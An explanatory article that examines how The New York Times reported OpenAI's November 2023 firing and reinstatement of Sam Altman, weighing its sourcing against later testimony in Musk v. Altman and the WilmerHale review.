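# Cade Metz and his New York Times colleagues on the firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

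## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how did the Times report it?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff pressed for his return, and late on 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, covered the crisis from its first day, and Mike Isaac, Tripp Mickle, Karen Weise and other colleagues soon joined him. They described it largely as a clash between people worried about AI's dangers and people set on growth and profit.

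### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, and planned to fund its research with private donations. Metz, Mickle and Isaac recounted that within a few years the founders realized computing would cost far more than individual donors would give. After Musk left in 2018, they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, including $1 billion from Microsoft. By November 2023, Microsoft had committed $13 billion.

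The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and OpenAI stated on its website that each director's duty was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". An investor could put billions into the company without getting a vote on who ran it.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three of them worked at the company: Altman, Brockman (its president and the board's chairman) and Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner was a director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Tasha McCauley was an entrepreneur and an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation. Metz wrote early on that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement treats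 advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who also sat on Microsoft's board; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining directors could not agree on successors. Two people familiar with the deliberations told Metz and colleagues that the directors vetted four candidates for one seat and deadlocked.

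OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, with no formal meeting and no warning. With three of the board's nine seats empty, a majority took four votes instead of five. The three independent directors therefore needed one insider, and Sutskever joined them.

### From the vote to the deal

The private events in this chronology, including the date of the vote, come mainly from *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the long reconstruction that the Times published on 9 December.

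- **16 November.** On a 15-minute video call, Sutskever and the three independent directors vote one by one to dismiss Altman.
- **17 November.** Around noon they tell Altman, who is in Las Vegas. The board names Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chairman. Brockman quits.
- **18 November.** D'Angelo and McCauley phone Altman before 8 a.m. to ask for help in steadying the company, and talks about his return begin.
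- **19 November.** The talks fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief in three days. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announces that he is hiring Altman and Brockman.
- **20 November.** More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees sign a letter saying they may follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signs too.
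- **21 November.** Altman gets his job back without a board seat and accepts an independent investigation. D'Angelo stays on the board, with two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

Other outlets reported the public events as they happened, so the record of those events does not depend on the Times's sources. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) carried Brockman's protest for the Associated Press the morning after the firing. *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lead new AI research* (Axios, 2023) covered Nadella's announcement and included the text of his post. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board replacing the one* (O'Brien, 2023), also from the Associated Press, included the company's statement of an "agreement in principle." The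 Times added an inside account of what the people involved wanted and why.

### Who wrote the stories, and on whose word

Metz wrote the first news story alone on 17 November. It reported the board's announcement, and little other information was available that evening. He and Mickle also published a profile of Murati the same day.

His second solo piece, "The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI", followed on 18 November and shaped much of the later coverage. In the text that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Metz cited three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking, who said that Sutskever thought the technology was dangerous and that Altman was too careless about the danger. Two of them also said that Sutskever's role at the company had been reduced and that he resented it. About half a dozen current and former employees described the mood inside OpenAI. Metz could not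 reach Altman, Sutskever or any of the independent directors.

By the day after the firing, the Times had also seen a message to OpenAI's staff in which the author ruled out both malfeasance and the company's safety practices as the cause. Metz printed this statement along with the account of Sutskever's motives, which came from people other than Sutskever, though the two were hard to reconcile.

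On 18 November, Isaac, Metz, Erin Griffith and Mickle reported that Altman was planning a new company. Isaac, Metz and Mickle wrote about the weekend's talks on the 19th. On the 20th, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported the staff's threat to leave en masse. Weise, who covered Microsoft for the paper, wrote about that company's side of the affair and had the sole byline on "How Microsoft's Satya Nadella Kept the 'Best Bromance in Tech' Alive", also dated 20 November.

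"Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding", by Metz, Mickle and Isaac, appeared on 21 November, and the Times updated it once the deal was done. Its evidence was better than the earlier coverage's because the reporters had seen an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner for co-writing a research paper he thought damaging to OpenAI. The email gave Altman's own words, not an anonymous source's version of them. It proves that he was angry with a director a few weeks before the firing, but not that the quarrel caused the firing. The reporters still relied on two unnamed people familiar with the board's deliberations for their account of its thinking.

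The same story has the first substantial on-record denial in the series. Three people told the reporters that researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, now a rival AI company, had first gone to the board and tried to have Altman pushed out. Anthropic replied through a named spokeswoman that its founders had negotiated an amicable exit, and added in a second statement that they had not tried to oust him. The Times published the claim and the denial side by side and did not resolve the disagreement.

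San Jose Inside's *Sam Altman Is Reinstated as OpenAI’s Chief Executive* reprints the Times's report on the reinstatement and credits it to Metz, Isaac, Mickle, Weise and Kevin Roose, a columnist at the paper. Someone close to the board's deliberations now gave its side, saying that Toner and McCauley had agreed to go because the board needed a fresh start, but that the directors feared it would look like an admission of error if they all resigned. Sutskever's lawyer spoke on the record. Altman phoned a Times reporter that night, but only to wish the reporter a lovely Thanksgiving.

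Halfway down, the San Jose Inside reprint runs without a break into a different Times article, *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?*, an explainer by Koblin, Granville and Karaian (2023) to which Metz and the others only contributed reporting. The remark that a dispute with a colleague "appears to have played a role" in the firing comes from the explainer, but a reader of the reprint could easily attribute it to Metz.

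The fullest account is "Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence", published on 9 December by Mickle, Metz, Isaac and Weise. They interviewed more than 25 people with knowledge of the events, quoted private text messages between Altman and the investor Ron Conway, and put more of the disputed points to the people concerned. Sutskever's lawyer said the claim that his client had threatened to quit was "categorically false". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered certain calls with directors quite differently. McCauley also appears to deny something in the story, but her denial is what she reportedly told other directors when they asked her, not a statement to the Times.

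Having more sources also let the reporters write more vividly in December, but vivid detail isn't necessarily better evidence. On the afternoon of the firing, OpenAI executives confronted the board on a video call, and Toner argued that even the company's destruction might be consistent with the board's mission. The reporters paraphrased her in November, citing three people on the call, and quoted her directly in December. The quotation may well be accurate, since the two versions agree in substance, but it appears to rely on what witnesses remembered some weeks later, and nobody has pointed to a recording.

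The figure of 25 also doesn't show whose side those people were on, and Altman's side probably had more people willing to talk. The Times reported that more than two dozen supporters gathered at his house on 18 November to work for his return. Four people had voted to fire him, and OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said in public. But some of the December scenes, such as a 4:30 a.m. call that woke D'Angelo, can only have come from the board's side or from people the board confided in.

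The last of these stories, "Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster", by Isaac, Mickle and Metz, appeared on 7 March 2024. It reported that Murati, whom the paper had until then portrayed mostly as a bystander, was involved in the events before the firing.

A shared byline does not show who reported what. Metz's name comes first on the 21 November story and Mickle's on the 9 December story, but an outsider cannot tell from the order who persuaded which source to talk. Only the two solo pieces can safely be credited to Metz alone. Four people share the byline on the December story, so it is a mistake to quote its claims as "Metz reported", as readers sometimes do.

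Some details changed between versions of the story. On 18 November Metz put OpenAI's staff at roughly 700, but by December the figure was 770, and the number of founders went from eleven to twelve. A more important change concerned the company's structure. Metz first wrote that Altman had turned OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser version, he and his colleagues wrote that Altman created a for-profit subsidiary after becoming chief executive in 2019. The later version fits the public record better, because OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019 and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars that July. It also describes the structure correctly, since four people with no duty to OpenAI's investors could hardly have fired its chief executive if it had simply become a for-profit company.

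### Two lawsuits

On 27 December 2023 the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of its articles to train AI systems. Metz and his colleagues disclosed the suit in the March 2024 story. The November stories and the December reconstruction appeared before the suit, the last of them by 18 days, but the Times says it had already raised its complaint with both companies in April 2023. Nothing in the stories suggests that the dispute slanted them, and much of the November coverage is, if anything, kinder to Altman than to the people who fired him.

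The main later check on the Times's reporting comes from the other case, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and other executives in February 2024, first in a California state court and from August in a federal one, arguing that they had betrayed the company's founding mission in favour of profit. Although the case was not about the firing, Altman's honesty mattered to Musk's argument, and Musk's lawyers questioned people at the centre of the November 2023 events under oath. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial, outside the courtroom) in October 2025, and Murati gave one as well. Toner also testified and described the documentation the board had relied on, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated summary of the trial coverage that should be used with caution. The trial opened with jury selection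 on 27 April 2026. Musk testified from 28 to 30 April, and later witnesses included Zilis and Nadella.

Sworn testimony has an advantage over the Times's anonymous sources because witnesses are named, face cross-examination and can be prosecuted for lying. But these witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and several had money or their reputations at stake. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also kept the question of whether AI threatens human survival out of the trial, so the record is more useful for establishing who told what to whom than for judging whose fears were justified.

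On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jurors therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, and nobody asked them whether the board was right about Altman.

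## Why did the board fire Altman, and was it a fight over safety?

In the announcement OpenAI (2023) posted on 17 November, the directors wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them and that this hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated. They mentioned OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits all humanity, but did not accuse Altman of endangering it. According to the December reconstruction in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, they accused Altman of lying to them when they spoke to about 15 executives on a call that afternoon, but cited legal reasons for giving no details.

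The next morning the staff received the message that Metz quoted, which ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practice" as the reason for the firing. Metz did not name its author, but Fortune (2023), drawing on Axios, identified him as Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Lightcap attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. He had no vote on the board and was trying to hold a frightened company together that weekend, so his memo is better evidence of what OpenAI's managers told the staff than of why four directors voted as they did.

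Metz had seen the memo, but he still organized his 18 November story around safety. In the Deccan Herald text, he wrote that a "conflict between fast growth and AI safety came into focus" when the board pushed Altman out. He tied Toner and McCauley to effective altruism and to the rationalists, a loose community devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members expect advanced AI to be dangerous. He added that Sutskever was increasingly aligned with those beliefs.

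Metz had three sources for Sutskever's worries, but he had only an affiliation for Toner and McCauley, and he cited nobody who said they voted because of it. He reported nothing about D'Angelo's beliefs, although the board needed D'Angelo's vote as much as theirs. In December the Times described all three independent directors as "united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans". That concern hardly sets them apart from Altman. Metz had written that fear of AI was fundamental to OpenAI's culture, and that its founders thought they were the right people to build it because they understood the risks.

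Outlets other than the Times also quickly framed the firing as a conflict between safety and commerce. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published within days of the firing, the writer recalled once asking Toner whether she would really halt the company's work on human-level AI, and said she had avoided the question. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) cited the Times among others and contrasted Toner's "take-it-slow" approach with Altman's appetite for speed. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Two years later, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close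 to effective altruism, and about that organization's personal ties to Anthropic. He had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association.

### Seats, chips and a fund

From 21 November the Times gave more space to complaints about trust. Metz and colleagues reported that Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the board, and that some directors thought he cared too much about expansion. A director could hold either complaint without the other. They also wrote that the deadlock over the empty board seats had hardened the divide between Altman and Brockman on one side and the remaining directors on the other. They did not report why each side objected to the other's candidates, so the deadlock could reflect a dispute about safety or a contest for control.

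The December story added that Altman had met investors in the Middle East in September 2023 to discuss making AI chips. Three people told the reporters that the board worried he wasn't sharing all his plans. The project was commercial, but the board's reported complaint was about disclosure. In the same story, two people said some directors worried that ChatGPT's success was "antithetical to creating safe AI". The reporters presented this as a worry that had grown since the chatbot's launch a year earlier, but did not show that it decided the vote.

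Another grievance concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), another second-hand summary, adds that a director overheard talk of the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Executives first explained Altman's ownership as a temporary tax measure and later as the faster way to set the fund up. Altman took neither fees nor a share of the profits, so the episode is poor evidence of greed. It better supports the board's own complaint, because the independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, had learned of his ownership by accident.

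### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a research paper about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. In the executive summary, which CSET, Toner's think tank at Georgetown, published, they define "costly signals" as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. They describe four kinds:

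- public commitments that tie the sender's hands;
- costs that the sender sinks at the start;
- costs that fall due later;
- costs that the sender pays up front but can recoup over time.

They then apply the idea to military AI, governments' promises about democratic AI, and the release of large language models. The last case study includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

The paper credited OpenAI with publishing a "system card" that set out the risks of GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, and that researchers had received well. But it argued that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the system card by leading competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Anthropic, according to the paper, had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur" by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company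 released something similar. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes this passage at length.

The Decoder overstated this criticism when it read it as an accusation that OpenAI had deliberately fuelled the hype around AI. The authors wrote that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", and they were referring mainly to corner-cutting by its competitors. Still, a sitting director had put her name to a comparison that favoured OpenAI's closest rival.

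In the email the Times saw, Altman called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data behind OpenAI's technology. He did not feel that he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this", and added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he also found Toner's article strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had expressed support for removing her or asking her to leave. His testimony supports what one anonymous source told the Times in November 2023, that he took part in discussions about her removal.

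Toner told Altman that the paper was merely academic. According to the December story, she offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) gives a less apologetic version, in which she emailed the other directors to tell them about the research and offer to answer questions.

The directors objected mainly to what Altman did next. People with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that he phoned other board members and said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. A day earlier, Bloomberg had printed the words he reportedly attributed to McCauley: "Helen's obviously got to go." When directors asked McCauley, she called the claim "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson told both outlets that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". The two reports agree closely,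 but both relied on unnamed sources, who may well have been the same people.

A misquotation would have mattered so much partly because the board was small. Removing a director took four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could supply three, so Altman needed one independent director to support removing Toner. Hearing that McCauley already supported it might have persuaded D'Angelo. Once Toner was gone, the three insiders would have outnumbered the two remaining independent directors. Nobody has shown that Altman was counting votes in this way, but his colleagues had reason to think the dispute was about more than a think-tank paper.

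Altman seems to have conceded part of the charge in private. Bloomberg reported that during the talks over his return, he offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The board worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the firing. According to The Decoder's account of Charles Duhigg's reporting in The New Yorker, Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and described the whole affair as normal boardroom debate. People offer apologies in negotiations for many reasons, but Altman's offer is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's suggestion that he simply remembered the calls differently.

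*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's own version, which she gave in a podcast interview in May 2024. After the paper came out, she said, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, at a time when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. If her chronology is right, the dispute over the paper gave directors who already distrusted Altman another reason to do so, rather than starting the move against him.

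### "The destruction of the company"

Toner's remark on the call with the executives on 17 November did more than any other to make the directors look like zealots. According to the Times's December version, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the board of violating its duties and told the directors that letting OpenAI die could not be one of them. Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

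Sutskever, who was on the call, confirmed the substance under oath. He recalled the executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at the time his own answer was "definitely" no. Toner repeated the idea to The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, in an interview that Robison summarized. In the same interview, she said a company lawyer had told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately.

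Toner's remark follows from OpenAI's structure. The directors owed their duty to humanity, and a board that could never accept the company's collapse would have little power to refuse its managers anything. The directors didn't necessarily want a collapse, though. Metz and colleagues reported in the same passage that the board thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman. The staff quoted Toner's point in their letter demanding his return, and the Columbia Journalism Review offered its own interpretation of it, as a way to stop anyone at OpenAI from building a dangerous AI. Toner was answering a threat the executives made after the firing, so her words show how she ranked the mission against the company, but not why she had voted to dismiss Altman the day before.

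### The evidence against a safety dispute

Toner has repeatedly denied that safety was the motive. After leaving the board, she wrote on X that the decision was about the directors' ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". On 7 December 2023, the Journal published her statement that the cause was a lack of trust, not AI safety. Two days later, the Times's reconstruction began with the directors' belief that Altman had been dishonest, but still described the firing as the culmination of a struggle between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a bonanza in it.

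Toner blamed "speculation" and did not single out the Times. Other critics of the safety explanation also tended to argue with the theory rather than with Metz. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, concluded from the Journal's later reporting that the board fired Altman for lying to it and to employees and for withholding important facts. If that reporting was accurate, he wrote in *OpenAI #12*, any responsible board would have removed Altman. The Times came closest to a reply in its December story, which kept the safety framing but added evidence pointing to trust as the issue.

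Toner had a personal stake in this argument, since people forgive a director more readily for firing a dishonest chief executive than for wrecking a company over a theory about AI. But she also gave examples in the 2024 interview. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright, and that the board had learned on Twitter of ChatGPT's launch.

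The law firm WilmerHale came to a similar view of the motive, according to a summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, its security, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately recounted its decision and reasons.

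The findings on the board's conduct were mixed. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had fired him on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns, which is hard to reconcile with their public claim to have followed "a deliberative review process". In his deposition, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

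These findings deserve some caution because OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary came from a committee of the new board, on the day that board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors who fired Altman had reported their reasons accurately, but the summary contains no finding on whether he had actually deceived them, which is the most important question for their charge against him.

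Toner's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* fits the WilmerHale summary. In a video shown to the jury in May 2026, she said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight.

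### Alleged untruths about safety review

The best evidence that the firing was connected to safety involves the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that reviewed new models before release. That evidence does not appear in Metz's 18 November story or in the two longer accounts that followed.

Two of the allegations come from Hagey's book, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also withheld from the directors the fact that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The accounts include no claim that either episode hurt anyone. But the directors had few ways to check OpenAI's safety practices, and if the allegations are true,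 Altman gave them one false report about those practices and withheld other important information.

The other allegation comes from Murati's sworn testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Kwon, who she said was general counsel at the time, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing" (*Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026, from the news digest Shopifreaks). TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, an aggregator and a weak source, adds that she made sure the model went through the review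 anyway.

The independent directors knew of this episode before they voted, because Sutskever had included it in the memo he sent them. But he testified that everything he knew about it came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, although at the time he had thought he did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

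Murati's testimony partly fixes that weakness, since she was describing what Altman and Kwon had said to her, but it can't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood his lawyers. It also doesn't show that the dispute was about speed. Murati accused Altman of giving her a false account of what the lawyers had decided, not of arguing openly for a weaker review and winning. WilmerHale could therefore rule out product safety as the motive even though some of the alleged untruths concerned safety review. The directors could decide that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about GPT-4 Turbo without thinking it dangerous. Metz was right that safety mattered in the firing, but the evidence since then supports a narrower claim than his, that the directors distrusted the person they depended on for information about safety. There is little evidence that they fired him to make OpenAI slow down.

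Part of Sutskever's testimony does fit the broader framing. He recalled that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other first, and the talks ended very quickly. A board with no particular view on safety might not have considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic, but the directors had already voted to fire Altman and were looking for a way out of a crisis.

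Questioned under oath by one of Musk's lawyers on 12 May 2026, Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

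## What part did Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati play?

Sutskever and Murati, both OpenAI executives, supplied much of the case against Altman. Sutskever wrote it up for the independent directors, mostly with material from Murati. Within days of the firing, both had signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return. The Times wrote about Sutskever's role from the start but didn't report Murati's until March 2024.

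### How long Sutskever had wanted Altman gone

In the Deccan Herald text of his 18 November story, Metz wrote that Sutskever led the four directors who pushed Altman out, and that he did so because he feared AI and resented his diminished role. Metz linked the resentment to the recent promotion of Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had helped oversee GPT-4, from a position below Sutskever's to one at the same level.

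Three days later, Metz and colleagues made Sutskever's turn against Altman look more recent. They wrote that he and other senior leaders had discussed removing Toner over her paper, and that shortly afterwards he "did the unexpected" and sided with the directors against Altman. The December reconstruction in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser doesn't quite fit that story. In it, Sutskever and the independent directors had been "whispering" behind Altman's back "for months", although Toner's paper had come out only in October.

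Sutskever's sworn account goes back further than either version. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He objected to the word "planning", because removing Altman wasn't feasible for most of that time. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The Times had described the directors quarrelling over the seats left empty in 2023, but those departures also gave Sutskever the board he was waiting for.

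Sutskever's change of side therefore surprised only people who didn't know what he thought. The Times was right that he had supported removing Toner, as he admitted under oath, but readers would be wrong to infer that he was on Altman's side until the last few weeks. He could have supported her removal while opposing Altman, since he disliked her article and, even without her, he and the two remaining independent directors would have had three votes out of five. Nothing shows that he reasoned this way.

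Some coverage of the trial erred in the other direction, overstating how long Sutskever spent gathering evidence. Reuters reported in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering it for the board, and The Star made the same claim in its headline, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he said he had spent a year considering removing Altman. He collected the screenshots after he had begun talking to the independent directors, when they asked him for supporting material.

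### Fear, resentment and the threat to quit

Pachocki's promotion can't have been what turned Sutskever against Altman. The Times dated the promotion to October 2023, and by then Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for most of a year.

It was still a real grievance. In a section about Pachocki in his memo to the directors, Sutskever accused Altman of undermining him and setting the two researchers against each other. Asked what the lie in this episode was, he testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". In December the Times's sources had said he felt slighted by a colleague's promotion. Both accounts could be true, and an outsider can't say how much of his anger came from the promotion and how much from what Altman told the two men.

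There is less evidence that fear of AI motivated Sutskever. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". At the trial, according to Reuters, he said that Altman's behavior did not help "any grand goal", which for him included building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match the human brain at any task). This connects his complaint to safety, but only because he thought people who couldn't trust their leader would do dangerous work badly. Metz's three sources may well have been right that he also thought Altman careless about the risks, but he didn't make that his main charge when he had to persuade the other directors.

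In the December story, two people said that after the promotion Sutskever told several directors he might quit, and that the board took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer flatly denied that he made the threat, and no sworn account has settled the matter.

The March 2024 story, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), gives a milder version, in which board members feared that Sutskever and Murati might leave because of Altman's behaviour and that other talent would follow. That fear could have led directors to take a complaint from Sutskever as an ultimatum when he didn't mean it as one.

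### Who approached whom?

In the March story, Isaac, Mickle and Metz also reported that Sutskever had gone to board members with complaints about Altman's manipulative behaviour. A lawyer for Sutskever denied that he had approached the board.

Later testimony has weakened that denial. Ortutay and O'Brien reported Toner's video testimony that a starting point for the firing was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, recorded the same statement in their courtroom notes. Toner has some reason to share the responsibility with a famous scientist, but Sutskever's own testimony makes her version likely. He had wanted Altman out for a year, and he had spoken to Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 before they discussed Altman's management. He also said that he gave the independent directors his view of Altman before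 he sent them anything in writing.

The sworn evidence supports the Times's claim that Sutskever approached directors with concerns. In denying this, the lawyer might have meant only that the directors requested the memo, which is true. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, by asking whether he had screenshots. The evidence against this denial is also a reason to give less weight to the earlier denial that Sutskever threatened to quit, though it doesn't prove that he did.

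### The 52-page memo

Sutskever sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent that to the board too.

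This strongly supports Metz's early claim that Sutskever led the move against Altman. But the independent directors weren't just following him, since they asked for the evidence and cast three of the four votes.

Sutskever said he was "pretty careful" with the memo and wanted to paint a picture from many small pieces of evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, however, and he testified that he "fully believed" what she told him. He left several of her claims unchecked:

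- He wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him so after a conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
- He repeated a claim from Murati about how Brockman had left an earlier job, without asking Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said.
- He described what he called subtle retaliation against Murati for giving Altman feedback, but did not speak to a colleague who had sat in on their meetings.

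In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to other people at OpenAI, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had, and he never discussed it with the other board members.

The directors thus had 52 pages that looked like the testimony of many people but depended heavily on Murati. The charges could still be true, since screenshots are better evidence than recollections and Murati later confirmed the most serious of her complaints under oath. But nothing in Sutskever's testimony shows that the directors checked her claims with the people named in the memo before they voted.

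### Did Anthropic's founders try first?

In the November story, Metz and his colleagues compared Sutskever's frustration to what they described as an earlier attempt by Anthropic's founders to remove Altman. Anthropic denied this.

Sutskever's memo provides some later evidence, though about a different target. In a section headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he wrote that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Under oath he said he didn't know the exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

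If this is right, the founders of Anthropic did fight over who should run OpenAI before they left. A demand to remove Brockman, OpenAI's president, could easily have become an attempt to remove Altman as people retold the story. Or they may have made the demand and, when Altman wouldn't answer it, gone to the board about him. Sutskever was on the other side of the quarrel and wrote about it years later, so he is a poor judge of what Amodei intended. The Times's claim still rests on three anonymous people, and the evidence from the memo fits Anthropic's denial at least as well as it fits the claim.

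### Murati's complaints

The March 2024 story gave Murati a larger part in the affair. In the December reconstruction, Nadella phoned her on the day of the firing to ask for the board's reasoning, and she "didn't have answers". Three months later, Isaac, Mickle and Metz reported that she had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership, and that in October 2023 she had taken her concerns to directors. She described a pattern in which Altman won colleagues' support for his decisions and undermined those who challenged him or took too long to decide.

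Murati replied on X that the reporters' sources were former board members who wanted to scapegoat her to save face. She said the board had asked her for feedback about Altman, and she had repeated what she had already told him. She described her relationship with him as "strong and productive" and said she had never supported the board's action. In a message to OpenAI's staff she wrote, "I fought the actions aggressively and we all worked to bring Sam back."

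The Decoder's headline overstated Murati's denial by reporting that she said she was "not involved". She admitted criticizing Altman to his face and to the board, but disputed who had started the conversation with the board and what she had wanted from it.

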